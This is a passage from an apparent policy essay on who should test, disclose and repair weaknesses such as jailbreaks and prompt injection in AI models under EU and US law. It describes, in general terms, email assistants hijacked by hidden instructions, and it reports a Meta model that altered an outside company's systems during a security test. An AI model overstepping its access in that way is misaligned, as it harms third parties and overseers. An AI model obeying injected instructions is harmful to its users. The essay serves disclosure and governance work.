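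The Jeep hack gave an attacker remote control of a moving car, while the thefts mainly exposed weak theft protection, even though some of the stolen cars later crashed. By that comparison, if stickers on a STOP sign reliably made a robotaxi drive through it, that weakness could well count as a defect. A human could still read the sign, but the robotaxi would have no driver to correct its mistake. The case is weaker for the cars in the sticker study, because their drivers are supposed to read the signs themselves. It is weaker still for the traffic cone, because the cone makes a car stop.

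Prosecuting someone who tampers with a sign does not repair the other cars with the same weakness, even if that person is guilty of a crime and, as the manufacturer could argue, to blame for any crash. NHTSA could reasonably ask how easily strangers can repeat the attack, how badly people could be hurt, and whether the manufacturer can prevent the attack without making the car less safe in ordinary traffic. A report from researchers would help answer these questions and make it hard for the manufacturer to claim later that it had not known about the weakness.

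## Duties to test, report and repair in European and American law

Waymo had to report its school-bus defect because American law has long required carmakers to do so. No single law of that kind covers developers of language models. The European Union spreads their duties over three laws, which deal with AI models, connected products and compensation for injuries. Several of the most important of these duties do not begin until December 2027. American states regulate only the largest developers, and the federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation.

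### Testing under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do serious harm across the European market. Under the main test, as described in *GPAI models*, an unofficial summary of the Act, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or arithmetical steps.

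Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Developers must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

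The Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A universal jailbreak that nobody has misused is therefore not a serious incident. Article 55 requires the developer to look for such jailbreaks, but not to report each one it finds or to warn competitors whose models may share the weakness.

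Article 55 also leaves the developer free to do all the testing itself. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, promise to give independent evaluators access to their models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not using their access to endanger the public. A company may delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code's protection is narrower than a general safe harbor because the companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators. It is also unclear whether the code helps people who have signed an NDA to join a private bounty.

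The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that offering a model only inside the developer's own chatbot normally counts as placing it on the market, so the Act still applies. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not uses of models with systemic risk.

Open-source developers get only a limited exemption. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists two duties that the Act lifts for free open-source models: writing technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of such a model must test it and report incidents as other providers do.

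The licence must also be free, and Kimi K3's probably isn't, because it restricts large companies that sell access to the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model developer only if it uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

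Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The company that builds the system must make it resilient to outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities, and the article expressly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 comes closer than any other European provision to a standard for worst-case performance, although it requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys.

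### Reporting and repair under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who develops a product and markets it under their own name. The Act covers free products if the manufacturer supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. It excludes cars, which have their own EU rules.

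Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product has had to follow a fixed timetable:

1. Within 24 hours it sends an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours it describes the product, the general nature of the exploit, and anything it or its users can do in the meantime.
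3. Within 14 days of having a remedy it sends a final report on the vulnerability's severity, the remedy and, if known, the attacker.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and the national team may do so if the manufacturer is too slow. In coordinated disclosure, users often hear nothing until a patch exists. The Act rightly treats an attack in progress differently, because attackers already know the method.

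A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the system owner's permission. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that American agencies use in deciding what to patch first. Good-faith testers are not malicious, so their reports don't start the 24-hour clock, and Barton-Cooper's email to xAI would not have started it either.

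The test also excludes much of the misuse of open-weight models. A criminal who jailbreaks a copy of DeepSeek on his own computer owns that system, so he has the owner's permission. If he instead hijacks a company's email agent that runs on DeepSeek, he acts without the owner's permission, and the agent's seller may have to report the attack.

Most of the rest of the Act, including its provisions on fines, applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to repair vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A manufacturer may stop repairing old versions of a program if users can move to the latest one for free and without paying to adapt their own hardware or software. This condition could be hard to meet for a language model, because the new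 version may need a bigger computer or break software that a customer built around the old one.

The Act should also make vulnerabilities easier to report. Manufacturers will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools. Anyone will be able to report a vulnerability directly to a national team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. The report cannot create new legal obligations for the person who makes it. But the Act doesn't give that person permission to test, so it does not stop a company from closing their account.

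### Open source and the question of money

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to open-source developers who do not make money from the software. Volunteers may accept donations, and companies may pay for some of the development, without making the project a commercial activity. A project usually does become commercial if its developers charge for the software, give it away in order to sell other services on the same platform, or require users to hand over personal data for unrelated purposes.

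An organisation that supports open-source software for commercial use without selling it may be an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in development. They cannot be fined for breaking the Act. The Allen Institute might count as a steward of OLMo if OLMo qualifies as software. KataGo's David Wu could not be a steward, because a steward must be an organisation with its own legal identity.

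Hosting sites also have light duties. Storing open-source files for others to download does not by itself make a site a distributor. Hugging Face would become one only if it supplied a model commercially.

These exemptions move the work of testing and repair to companies that use free components in their own products. Such a company must check a component before building it in, for example by looking it up in a vulnerability database or running its own security tests. If the company later finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell whoever maintains the component, repair its own product, and share any fix it has written. A volunteer maintainer has no duty to use the fix.

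### Compensation for people who are harmed

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so older models remain under the previous directive.

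The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a criminal exploited the vulnerability, but it may be reduced if the victim carelessly failed to install an available update.

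Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the product left their control. They lose this defence if the product is defective because it lacks a security update needed to keep it safe, unless supplying or installing the update was beyond their control. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to provide updates, but a company that withholds one may be liable for the resulting harm. Someone who downloads a model and ignores the corrected version would probably have a weak claim against its developer.

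A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states can limit this defence. Manufacturers would struggle to use it for prompt injection, which researchers have known about for years. The parties would instead dispute how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a product that no manufacturer can make completely safe.

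According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company could not escape liability simply by listing every possible failure. OLMo's warning about legal advice is useful to software companies, but a company that sold a legal assistant anyway could not rely on a similar warning in its own manual if the product was unsafe.

The directive's rules on harm are narrower than its rules on defects. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for business, or the loss of private data. A family could claim if a hijacked assistant destroyed photographs they could not recover. The directive excludes purely economic losses and breaches of privacy, so it would probably not help if the assistant leaked a password and a thief emptied the family's bank account, though other laws might.

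The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds that software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from the manufacturer but not from the volunteer who supplied it. A company that substantially modifies a model and sells the result becomes liable as its manufacturer. For a product from outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer, which may be easier than suing a developer in China.

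### Are weights a product, and is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, so whether a weights file is software matters only for the other two laws. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A weights file consists mostly of numbers and can't be run without a separate program that performs the calculations, and on a strict reading only that program is code.

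There is a good argument against the strict reading. The Act includes components that a manufacturer sells separately, and a weights file is useful only as part of a working system. Its numbers determine what the system does, just as code does. A rule that covered the program for running a model but not the model itself would leave out the part most likely to fail. Even if the numbers alone do not qualify, the whole package may, because developers usually publish weights together with configuration files and some code.

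The Product Liability Directive raises the same difficulty because it excludes information, including the content of digital files and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that weights are only information until somebody runs them. But the directive includes files that control machines such as 3D printers, because a defective file can lead directly to injury. It also defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that a manufacturer integrates into a product. Once weights are part of a commercial product, a victim can therefore bring a claim against its manufacturer, regardless of how a court classifies the weights as a separate file.

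An American court made a similar distinction in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed product-liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The decision concerned a complete app, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat model weights that a developer gives away. No European court appears to have decided the question.

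The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as something that could harm computer systems, their users and other people. A weakness that allows agent hijacking easily qualifies, since an attacker who uses it to make an email assistant forward passwords harms the assistant's user. It qualifies even if the developer does not know how to fix it.

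A jailbreak that extracts weapon instructions is harder to classify. The model leaks no private data and keeps working, but the jailbreak endangers people who may never have used the model. The reference to other people arguably covers them. The opposing argument is that cybersecurity law protects people from attacks on computers, not from every harmful use of what someone learns with one. A jailbreak that makes a model write a working exploit falls between these categories, because the exploit attacks a computer, but not the one running the jailbroken model.

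Outside European law, the CVE catalogue defines "vulnerability" narrowly, while Transluce's definition covers universal jailbreaks. If regulators read the term narrowly, the 24-hour reporting duty will cover attacks on users but not most of the dangerous misuse by users.

A developer's legal duties can depend as much on how people reach a model as on what a jailbreak does. The Cyber Resilience Act treats an online service as part of a product only if the product needs the service to work and the manufacturer is responsible for developing it. The Act would therefore cover a company's language model if the company's phone app depends on it. A chatbot that people open only in a browser is more likely to count as a separate service under other EU security rules, although the same jailbreak may work on both. The Product Liability Directive does not distinguish between the app and the browser service.

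### State laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

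Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. Most kinds of critical incident require that someone has already been hurt, so a developer that discovers a jailbreak would not ordinarily have to report it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

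SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a large company has the same duties whether it publishes the weights or keeps them private. The law does not cover small developers and volunteers because they cannot afford the amount of computing that would bring them under it.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law requires a developer to repair a particular weakness within a fixed time, or gives an official a power like the Commission's to order a recall.

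Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and meet standards of independence, and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

Licensing could help customers tell a serious audit from advertising. If the certificate also provided a legal defence, the quality of the audit would matter far more, because the certificate could defeat a victim's claim. KataGo's retrained networks would have passed an audit that used only the old attacks. An auditor would have to search for new ones, which costs more, and would often depend on the developer for access and payment. AB 1405 addresses the auditor's independence but cannot ensure that the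 search is thorough.

### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has so far avoided mandatory testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to assess models' hacking abilities with classified tests. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

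An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to run known tests and attempt some new ones. The order mentions only ability, and because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether it also measures resistance to jailbreaks.

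This part of the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence on Anthropic, so developers may reasonably doubt how voluntary the scheme is.

The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. It is meant to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, stop organisations from duplicating one another's scans, and coordinate the distribution of patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. This clearinghouse differs greatly from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, because it uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software and the order doesn't require it to accept reports of flaws in the AI. It could handle such reports, since CISA already has experience with disclosures, but the Treasury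 would need staff who could grade jailbreaks.

The order gives independent testers no protection. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and does not mention good-faith research.

The US government's AI risk review may not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it "apparently" excludes them, and attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. His article is an opinion piece about a programme that publishes little. The order's text does not exclude open-weight models, but its timetable suits closed models better, because a developer who publishes weights to everyone at once may not release them to trusted partners first.

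MacCarthy thinks excluding models with published weights from the review makes no sense. In August Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, so that version could be exempt from the review even though it might have the same fault and more people would be able to use it.

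MacCarthy defends testing an open model's safeguards against the common objection that it is pointless when anyone can remove them. He argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This comparison is weak, because the developer of a closed model controls fine-tuning on its own service and can watch for suspicious use. His stronger argument is that ordinary use of an open model also creates risks, and most businesses that download one don't want to remove its safeguards. They would benefit from knowing that the model was easy to hijack.

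If open models were excluded, CAISI could still test them separately, as it did with Kimi K3. But CAISI chooses which models to test this way, and developers have no agreed period in which to respond before release.

State laws may also lose some force. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) links the June order to a December 2025 order that aims to override state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain valid unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

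### One weakness, three kinds of release

Suppose a language model obeys instructions hidden in emails, and a criminal in Germany uses this to take over people's email assistants. Training the model took less computing power than either the European or the Californian threshold. A volunteer might have given the model away, a company might have published the weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service, or a deployer might have built the model into a paid email app. The table shows each party's duties under European law, assuming that weights count as software.

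| | Volunteer | Company publishing open weights | Deployer selling the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | No duty | Assess security risks before release, from December 2027 | Assess the whole app, including the model, from December 2027 |
| Report the attacks | No duty | Within 24 hours of learning of them; inform affected users | Within 24 hours of learning of them; inform affected users |
| Repair | No duty | Publish a corrected version, from December 2027 | Repair the app, from December 2027 |
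| Compensate victims | Not liable under the directive | Possibly liable | Liable for the app, even if the fault is in a volunteer's model |

A volunteer who publishes a model has no duties because nobody is selling anything. The volunteer need not warn anyone even after learning that criminals are using the model to rob people. A strict duty might persuade volunteers to stop publishing, but a German user cannot tell from the file that no one is responsible for it.

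The company has to report because it uses the free model to earn money elsewhere. If it published the model without a commercial purpose, it would have at most the lighter duties of a steward. Informing users would be difficult, since the company may not know who downloaded the weights. From December 2027, it could meet its duty to repair by publishing a corrected version, even though the old copies would still follow the criminal's instructions.

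The deployer has the most duties and the most options. It can put a filter in front of the model, stop the app from forwarding passwords, or switch to another model. It must take such a step even if the volunteer or company never produces a repair. A small deployer may find the testing expensive. The smallest businesses must still report, but they will not be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

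If the model had crossed the European threshold, the company would also have to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the AI Office, no matter how free the model's licence was. The deployer would not take on those duties just by using the model. If the deployer sold the same technology as a tool for screening job applications, it would have to meet Article 15's robustness standard from December 2027.

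In the United States, neither the state laws in force nor the June order would require any of the three to test, report or repair. The victims could still sue under ordinary state law, and the deployer's customers might have rights under their contracts.

European law has a gap too. A hospital might download the volunteer's model and use it to sort its staff's email without selling it. EU security rules for essential services may require the hospital to protect its network, but no manufacturer has to test the model, warn the hospital about the attacks or supply a repair.

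## Who should test and who should disclose

European law gives most duties to whoever makes money from a product. But the seller isn't always the one who can find a weakness or repair it, as the six cases show.

| Case | Who found the weakness | Who heard first | Who made it public | Who could repair it | Copies the repair reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's rings | Academic researchers | David Wu | The researchers | Wu, in part | Those whose owners installed a newer network; nobody counted them |
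| Jailbreak of Grok | Barton-Cooper | xAI | Barton-Cooper, without the method | xAI | Unknown, as xAI never replied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's researchers | Anthropic, then the US government | Anthropic, after the government's order | Anthropic | All |
| OLMo and gpt-oss | Invited outsiders | The developers | The organisers and some participants | The developers, in later versions; each holder, in their own copy | None known |
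| DeepSeek and Kimi | Government testers | Government officials | CAISI, with UK AISI for Kimi K3 | The developers, in later versions; each holder, in their own copy | None known |
| Waymo and school buses | Waymo's engineers and a school district | Waymo and NHTSA, after a news report | News outlets, then NHTSA | Waymo | All 3,067 cars, though violations continued |

Somebody outside the company found the weakness in five of the six cases, and in the sixth a school district recorded failures that continued after Waymo's repair. This probably overstates how much outsiders find, because when a developer quietly repairs a weakness it found in its own model, nobody else hears about it and it can't appear in the table. The last column is more reliable, and it shows that a repair reached every copy only when one company ran them all.

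### Four candidates

The developer has the best chance of finding a weakness early. It can train attackers against the weights, search its logs for suspicious prompts, and test again after a fix. But it would rather find nothing serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose panel of outside experts grades AI companies on safety. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

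Even an honest developer may be too optimistic. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the companies most eager to release their models may be the ones that judge them safest, even if irrationally. Developers also lack a common standard that would correct this optimism. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that, with minimal evaluation, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release with open weights.

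Independent testers have no product to protect, and they try things that the developer did not think of. But in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) doubts that they are as independent as they look. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and he thinks many of these founders probably still have a financial stake in their old employers. The organisations also need developers' permission to test closed models properly, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers. They don't need permission to test open-weight models, but they still have to pay for the computing.

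The deployer knows what the model can do in its product. A bank, for example, knows whether its assistant can only answer questions or can also move money. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a broker using a general-purpose model is likely to be better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law. But a deployer usually can't retrain a closed model, and a small deployer may have nobody who could design a test attack.

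Governments can force companies to answer questions and can keep dangerous methods secret. They can also act too fast, as happened with Fable 5, or withhold useful results, as happened with DeepSeek R1. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that regulators tend to know less than the companies they supervise and may fall under those companies' influence. Governments are therefore better suited to making companies test and checking disputed results than to doing most of the testing themselves.

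### The cheapest cost avoider

Courts face a similar choice after an accident that several people could have prevented. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", roughly the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972, quoted in Pardolesi and Tassone, *Guido Calabresi on Torts*) gives a more exact version, in which the court looks for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison.

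Ordinary negligence law requires a harder calculation. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a $50,000 filter would have removed a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million theft. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should have bought the filter. But nobody can give a reliable P for a weakness that nobody has found yet. Calabresi's test avoids this problem, because the court decides only who should have done the calculation. That party then pays for any accident, and so has a reason to get the calculation right.

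Pardolesi and Tassone describe how a court in Venice used this reasoning in 2003 to hold the education authorities liable after a girl fell against a glass wall in her school's gym. The school controlled the room and could have fitted unbreakable glass, while the girl could hardly have protected herself except by missing the class. Similarly, someone whose email assistant obeys a criminal's hidden instructions could have done little to prevent it except not use the assistant.

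People disagree about which party can prevent AI harms at the lowest cost. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies that usually favour making developers liable, especially as models act more independently and developers know more than the companies using them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) recommends joint liability when an attacker feeds a model bad data. When a deployer adapts an open model, the paper recommends holding the deployer liable first and exempting the developer only if it disclosed enough about what went into the model.

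### Finding, telling, repairing and warning

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the duties as one. The developer can usually find weaknesses in the model itself most cheaply, because one search benefits every deployer. If a thorough search costs $1 million and a thousand companies use the model, the developer's search costs $1,000 per company. The deployer is better placed to find faults in its own setup, such as the badly connected filter at DEF CON. The developer should therefore have to test the model, and each deployer should have to test its own setup.

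But the cheapest cost avoider must also be willing to act on what it learns, and a developer that benefits from mild findings may not be. The developer should therefore have to test its AI system and let outsiders test it too. Deployers' tests cannot replace these, and a duty that fell only on deployers might lead developers to do less. Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a co-author have modeled such reactions mathematically, with a developer and a deployer each deciding how much to spend on safety. According to Fast Company Middle East, the regulator in their model can set a minimum for either company or both.

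Whoever knows about a weakness should have the duty to disclose it, because doing so takes them little effort. The finder should tell the developer, who should then tell its deployers and any competitors whose models may share the weakness. An unpaid finder should not have to work out which of a dozen companies are affected, because a coordinator could do so far more easily. Confidentiality agreements make disclosure much harder than it needs to be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 avoids this problem by letting finders report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

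Whoever controls a running copy of a model should repair it. Anthropic controlled Fable 5, but a hospital that runs a model on its own server controls that copy. A developer that earns money from an open model should also supply corrected weights, since few hospitals could produce their own.

The best party to give a warning is the one that can reach the people at risk. This is often the deployer, which knows its customers, but the children crossing in front of Waymo's cars weren't Waymo's customers. A public notice from NHTSA could at least reach their schools. With open models, the developer should put the warning alongside the model files and the deployer should pass it on. Users can't be the main safeguard. Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, discusses a series of posts on bad code, which argue that programmers and users both take too few precautions.

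### When a record becomes evidence

The main objection to holding developers liable is that it may discourage them from looking for weaknesses. A company that investigates and documents its model's risks creates a record that a victim's lawyers could use to prove negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises a similar concern about claims that depend on what the company knew, since developers might avoid such claims by not examining what their models say or why.

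Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this fear of liability may help explain why companies ignore jailbreak reports. They don't show that it was xAI's reason, but AI companies do worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

Ramakrishnan compares AI developers to makers of toxic substances, who have had the same reason not to test their products. He also warns that fear of lawsuits could encourage a company to publish a model's weights, which it can never take back. If a criminal plans a cyberattack using a model on the developer's own service, the developer's logs may prove it, but if he uses a downloaded copy, his victims may never find out which model it was.

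Not testing is also risky for the company. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly, which it could not have argued without test records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how a company manages risk can make development safer and cheaper, because American courts already use voluntary standards to judge whether a company behaved reasonably.

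A company that expects bad results may still prefer not to know, and a legal duty to test would take away that choice. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest either such a duty or a rule that treats investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan, a co-author, has since argued that strict liability could make the problem worse, because evidence of fault would still tend to increase the damages and the company would have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm.

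The threat of a lawsuit also has little effect when the possible damage is much greater than the company's wealth. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. Spending $50 million on safety would reduce the risk to 0.5 per cent, while spending $200 million would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. The extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the extra spending would reduce its expected losses by just $20 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law here because a careful developer might not have to pay at all. But on his figures, even a guarantee of escaping liability would be worth only $25 million to a developer already spending $50 million, much less than the extra $150 million, so a direct safety requirement would do more than either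 kind of liability.

Companies might investigate more willingly if the law protected them for doing so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they accept private oversight. A weaker version would presume that developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such protections would give companies little reason to do more than the minimum.

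A narrower protection could cover a developer's report of a weakness but not its response to the weakness. Suppose a developer confirms in March that attackers can hijack its email agent, and reports this within a week. If it also adds a filter, a court should not treat the report as an admission of negligence. If it does nothing further and a customer loses money in September, the report should count against it.

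Companies that ignore reports should also pay a penalty. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that causes harm and did not make reasonable efforts to discover and disclose it, or did not hire competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. He doubts penalties after the event would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials to have the legal power to check a developer's work before anyone is hurt.

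The reporting period should start when the company receives a report it can reproduce. Waymo says its five-day period started in December, when it decided that the school-bus fault was a safety defect, although its engineers had identified the behaviour in October. If a company can decide when the period starts, it can delay its report without breaking the rule.

### Who pays

Testing still costs money long after a product is finished. *Who Pays?* (2017), an essay about ordinary software, observes that too few companies spend enough on security at the start and that even very secure systems need patches later. It asks who should pay after the first few years. The question is harder for AI models because each repair may require a new search for attacks. For KataGo, that search took far more computing than the retraining.

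A company that earns money from a model should pay for most of its testing. Calabresi similarly argued that manufacturers should bear the cost of accidents because they can spread it among their customers through prices. But a tester who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The developer could instead pay into a fund, and a public body or coordinator could choose the testers and grade the results.

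The fund should also pay finders properly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

Insurers could put some pressure on developers by charging careless ones higher premiums. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where the law has long required operators to carry liability insurance. But they note that insurers may be unable to cover AI catastrophes whose likelihood and cost nobody can estimate.

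Some open-weight developers will not pay for tests, or are outside the jurisdiction of the government that wants them. In those cases, public institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI should test the most widely used models at taxpayers' expense. Deployers could share the cost of more specialised tests. For example, hospitals using the same model could jointly fund one study of whether it obeys instructions hidden in patients' emails, instead of each commissioning its own.

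### What to ask of unpaid developers

A volunteer like Wu has no customers to help pay for testing, so it would be unfair to give him a company's duties. A company that builds a free model into a product should test the model for that use, because the company chose the use and earns money from it.

Volunteers can still do things that take little effort, such as providing an address for reports, listing known weaknesses beside the files, and announcing when they stop maintaining a model. If they learn of a dangerous weakness that they can't repair, they should still tell users. Being unpaid does not excuse recklessness. Under American negligence law, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A volunteer who knows that a model could help someone cause serious harm therefore has good reason to get help testing it before publishing the weights.

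Some free models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi, come from companies that can afford to test them. These companies should not get the allowances due to volunteer developers merely because their models are free to download.

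## What can be done when a released model stays exploitable

Paying for tests doesn't guarantee a repair. A company may confirm that its open-weight model follows instructions hidden in emails, work on the problem for months, and still have no fix to offer the people running the model. Whoever found the weakness then has to decide whether to publish it. Hosts, deployers and governments have to decide what to do about copies that will stay exploitable.

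### Publishing an exploit that has no patch

Publishing a weakness informs both attackers and defenders, so its effect depends largely on which of them can make more use of the information. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analyze this question for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication helps attackers if they have the skill to use the method and would not have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if an effective solution exists, somebody will work on it, and it is easy to distribute.

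Software usually does well on the last two points, because a vendor can often close a hole completely and send the patch to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI often does worse. They are mainly concerned with people using AI to harm others, where the weakness may be in society rather than in a program. For example, if criminals learn to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, engineers can't patch the victim's trust in that voice. The argument also applies to defects in AI systems themselves, and the KataGo case supports it. A strong player learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records, and Wu's retraining did not stop new versions of it.

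The best evidence for disclosure comes from software vendors. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise its chance of doing so within 30 days from 26 to 53 per cent.

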